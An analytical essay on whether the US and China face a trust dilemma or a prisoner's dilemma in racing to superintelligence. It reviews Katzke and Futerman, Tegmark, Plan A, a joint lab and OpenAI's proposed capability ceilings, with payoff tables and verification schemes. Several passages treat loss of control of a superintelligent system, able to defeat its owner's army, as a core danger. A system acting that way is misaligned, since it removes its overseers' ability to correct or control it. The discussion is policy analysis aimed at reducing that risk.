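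The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage. Its military capability would have to jump very suddenly, because otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene in time. The technology would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

The second is that governments are rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.

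If both assumptions are true, Katzke and Futerman think the winner would have to survive three dangers:

- **War.** A rival that understood the stakes might attack the project before it was finished, which is also the prediction behind MAIM.
- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. The sudden jump in capability would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it.
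- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their own country.

America could avoid the danger of war if China hadn't noticed what superintelligence could do, but then America would have nobody to race. It could also avoid the danger by keeping its project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. China might also hold back if it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety. Spying makes this worse, because America gains no lead if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

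Katzke and Futerman discuss the third danger mainly as a threat to American democracy, but the Communist Party has a similar problem, because whoever ran the winning Chinese laboratory might become more powerful than the Politburo. Even leaders who were indifferent to AI accidents could take that risk seriously.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but race if they expect the other to race. Many people picture it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. These are the values they use to illustrate a trust dilemma:

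| | America holds back | America races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 10 for each | America 2, China 0 |
| China races | China 2, America 0 | 1 for each |

(One can read the table they printed the other way round, with the 2 going to the country that holds back, but then it wouldn't be a trust dilemma.)

Suppose China thinks America will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p to China, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so China holds back if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still work. They also expect a deal to need little enforcement, since a country that trusted the other to comply would gain nothing by cheating.

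Katzke and Futerman do see one serious obstacle, which they take from the political scientists Coe and Vaynman. Inspections that reveal enough to prove a country is keeping its promise often reveal enough to help an enemy attack it. Katzke and Futerman think countries could reduce this problem by keeping the largest training sites separate from the computers that run military AI. Inspectors could then visit the training sites without learning much about the armed forces.

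In a trust dilemma, delaying a deal to gain a lead does harm. If America visibly races, China will think American restraint less likely, and may start racing for that reason alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would race anyway, so America would lose much less by pursuing a lead.

### When would it be a prisoner's dilemma?

The answer depends heavily on what a country would gain by racing while the other held back. Katzke and Futerman set this at 2. Here is what happens if it is higher and the other values stay the same:

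| Value of racing alone | How likely must American restraint be for China to hold back? |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 11% |
| 6 | More than 20% |
| 9 | More than 50% |
| 12 | China races even if it is certain of American restraint |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. Which row of the table a government falls in depends mostly on how confident it is of winning safely. Suppose a safe victory is worth 20 to China and a disaster is worth nothing. Racing alone is then worth 2 if China sees a 10% chance of a safe victory, and 12 if it sees a 60% chance. So Katzke and Futerman disagree with someone like Aschenbrenner largely about whether governments will, or should, trust their own engineers.

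A government can even race while it fears losing control of superintelligence. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, America believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. America therefore builds. But if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, America would hold back, even though it still put the risk of losing control at 10%.

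Racing alone would look more attractive to a China that is indifferent to the risk of losing control of AI, though it would still have to worry about an American attack and about powerful people at home. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand the strategic importance of superintelligence, but Beijing could understand this without fearing an accident. Their argument therefore works best if China has at least some fear of losing control, contrary to the indifference assumption.

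Another objection is that countries don't make these choices as single players. A company that stops while its competitors continue could lose its business, even if its country would be better off. Politicians want economic growth while they are in office. When asked in September whether the AI industry should slow down, Trump said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If domestic politics rewards winning strongly enough, two governments could face a prisoner's dilemma even though their countries face a trust dilemma.

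Katzke and Futerman partly answer this by proposing to restrict only projects aimed at superintelligence, so companies could go on selling ordinary AI. That helps little if companies reach superintelligence by gradually improving what they already sell. But gradual improvement also weakens the case for racing, because the sudden military jump that made the race so urgent becomes less likely.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

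Tegmark argues more simply that people will probably learn to build AGI before they learn to control it, just as they learned to build flying machines before mechanical birds. If so, the country that wins the race will lose control along with everyone else.

Tegmark's claim is stronger than Katzke and Futerman's. In the trust dilemma they describe, a country should race if it expects its rival to. In Tegmark's suicide race, a country gains nothing by racing even then, because it would suffer the disaster whichever country caused it. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on trusting China.

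His alternative does not begin with a treaty either. He wants countries to go ahead at full speed with "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as discovering medicines. Each government would set safety standards for its own companies, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and would do so to protect its people and its hold on power.

Companies could sell any tool that met the standards, but they could release AGI only after showing that they could control it. For the most dangerous systems, the standards would cover development too. Tegmark wants AGI developers to give numerical guarantees, like the makers of jet engines, whose engines must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour. Once America and China both had such rules, their regulators could share what they had learned, make the rules more alike and press other countries to adopt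 them.

The main advantage of this plan is that America could start today without asking Beijing. Kokotajlo now thinks, similarly, that America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules. Because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, he expects slowing America to slow China too.

But American standards wouldn't protect Americans from a Chinese accident. Beijing would have to reach the same conclusion about its own laboratories and keep to it while other countries were tempted to race. In the example where America fears a Chinese project more than its own, America builds its own out of national self-interest. Tegmark's plan works only if governments are much more pessimistic about controlling AGI than America is in that example.

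### What do the critics assume about Beijing?

People who want to cooperate now also have to explain what would persuade China. Katzke and Futerman's argument assumes that the Chinese government understands the dangers and acts rationally, and Tegmark's assumes that it doubts its own ability to control AGI. If Beijing is indifferent to the risks, both arguments are weaker.

When Tegmark's essay appeared, a mostly sympathetic reader asked him whether anything would make him give up on cooperation and support an entente strategy. The reader wanted to know what America should do if it became clear that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible.

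Tegmark replied that each country would hold back out of self-interest, not just because of an agreement, since neither the American government nor the Communist Party wants to lose power to a machine. He thought leaders in both countries hadn't understood this yet.

That is consistent with his view of the race, but it doesn't really answer the question. If Beijing never understood, America would still face a rival heading for disaster, and American safety standards wouldn't stop that. Tegmark could say that racing would only make the disaster come sooner, but this depends on his belief that nobody can control AGI in time. Good evidence that a careful developer could control it would change the argument more than any evidence about China.

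If China refused mutual limits with fair inspections, that would be strong evidence against critics whose case depends on Chinese cooperation. So would the discovery of a large secret state project, or a decision by China to speed up AI development after a serious accident in a Chinese laboratory. A refusal to leave the frontier to America would be very weak evidence, because a frightened China might refuse that too.

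Nobody has yet tested this by making Beijing the mutual offer. The reader who questioned Tegmark also said that many people have an incentive to declare cooperation impossible without strong evidence. That seems right, though people who fear AI have a similar incentive to believe that Beijing shares their fear.

### What current proposals ask China to believe

The most detailed proposal for a mutual deal is *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040. America and China would jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither had to worry about the other "cutting corners and racing ahead", in the words of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*.

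Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped with the scenario, explains why its authors expect China to agree. They wrote America as unusually wise but tried to make every other country follow its own incentives. In the scenario, Chinese leaders share some American fears, including the fear of extinction. They also know they are losing, so an enforced tie would be better for them.

The second reason could persuade even an indifferent China. In the earlier model, catching up was worth 100 to China, and a tie would give it much of that without the risk of losing the race. As in an entente strategy, China's being behind would help bring about a deal, but China would be accepting equality rather than second place.

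Seeking a deal now is difficult because America would have to give up its lead. Plan A avoids this problem by assuming a wise American president, so its weakest point is probably Washington. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Plan A is designed to work without trust. The two countries would ban rapid, AI-driven leaps in AI research, publish their research and let other companies and countries catch up. They would also make the deal reversible, so that if it collapsed, neither could race with ten or a hundred times the computing power it had when it signed. Each could have kill switches for the other's new data centres, or they could build the new centres in third countries. America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy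 the centres without starting a world war.

Plan A estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be found, and that China would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous breakthrough with the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that about 5% might remain unaccounted for. If they are right, a cheater might have three times as many hidden chips as Plan A allows for, and the agreement would be safe for a shorter time.

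Other proposals depend on China believing different things. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by America and China limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving today's useful AI available. A tie would also be part of the appeal here, but China would gain less from it because neither country would be moving towards superintelligence. China would probably have to believe that nobody could yet build superintelligence safely.

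The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have suggested a joint US–China laboratory. If China did not fear AI, it could find this attractive, since it would share in the technology and not only in the benefits. But it would have to believe that America was not hiding a better project at home and would not seize the shared one. Americans who race because of China's regime would presumably hate the idea, because it would give the Communist Party the technology they want to keep from it.

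On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs could raise the limit as safety methods improved, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They call for a commitment from "every frontier lab", which would work only if Chinese labs joined.

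A shared ceiling would bind the leader first. If American labs stopped at a ceiling they had already reached, Chinese labs seven months behind could keep working and catch up in about seven months at their present pace. A Chinese lab would therefore give up little at first by signing, even if it had no fear of AI. The deal would be tested when that lab reached the ceiling and had to trust that the American labs hadn't gone past it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't explain where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

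| Proposal | What China would have to believe |
|---|---|
| Plan A | A tie is better than its chances in the race, and inspectors can find nearly all of America's chips |
| The 2025 agreement to prevent superintelligence | Nobody can build superintelligence safely yet |
| A joint laboratory | America has no secret project and won't seize the shared one |
| OpenAI's limits | American companies will stay below the ceiling |
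| Tegmark's safety standards | Its own laboratories can't control AGI |

Only the 2025 agreement and Tegmark's standards clearly depend on China fearing the technology. The other proposals could appeal to China even if it only expected to lose the race, although fear would make it more likely to comply. None of the proposals requires China to leave frontier AI development to America.

### Could America pursue a lead and talks together?

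America can pursue a lead and seek talks at the same time, and some people who want a lead now also want talks. In May, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said America could use its lead to create a global governance body that includes China, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* argued that America should lead the work on international standards.

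Amodei has moved further and no longer wants to wait for a commanding lead before trying to coordinate with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recommends seeking coordination on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

This is partly because he wants an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. America's lead is too short to provide that. If American labs took a year longer to reach a critical level, Chinese labs seven months behind them would get there five months earlier than they did, assuming the Chinese labs kept up their present pace. America would need a longer lead, a slower China, or both. If Kokotajlo is right that Chinese labs depend heavily on American progress, they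 would slow down somewhat anyway, but relying on this would be risky.

Pursuing a lead makes the talks harder. In his September essay, Amodei also asked Washington to tighten chip controls. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). An American might see the controls as a precaution in case the talks fail, but they probably strengthened Beijing's suspicion that safety was an excuse to hold China back.

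Talks could also weaken America's lead. Inspectors might learn how American laboratories work, and a slowdown would give Chinese companies time to catch up. Plan A narrows the lead deliberately, so that several countries reach the frontier together. This would be a serious drawback for Amodei, who wants to slow down without sacrificing America's lead.

Chip controls could help the talks if America were willing to trade them. For example, it could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, and restore them if China cheated. But if Washington intends to keep the controls whatever China does, they would help only by keeping China behind. China's limited interest in H200s also suggests that America would have to offer better chips, the concession that supporters of a lead would least like to make.

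Katzke and Futerman suggest a less ambitious approach, in which America could try to keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. It could go on competing in chips, medicine and ordinary software while offering China mutual limits on the largest and most dangerous projects. This would require less of both sides than Plan A and would leave America with a lead if the talks failed. But Beijing would have to be able to distinguish general competition from a race to superintelligence, which is difficult when the same American companies are working on both in the same data centres.
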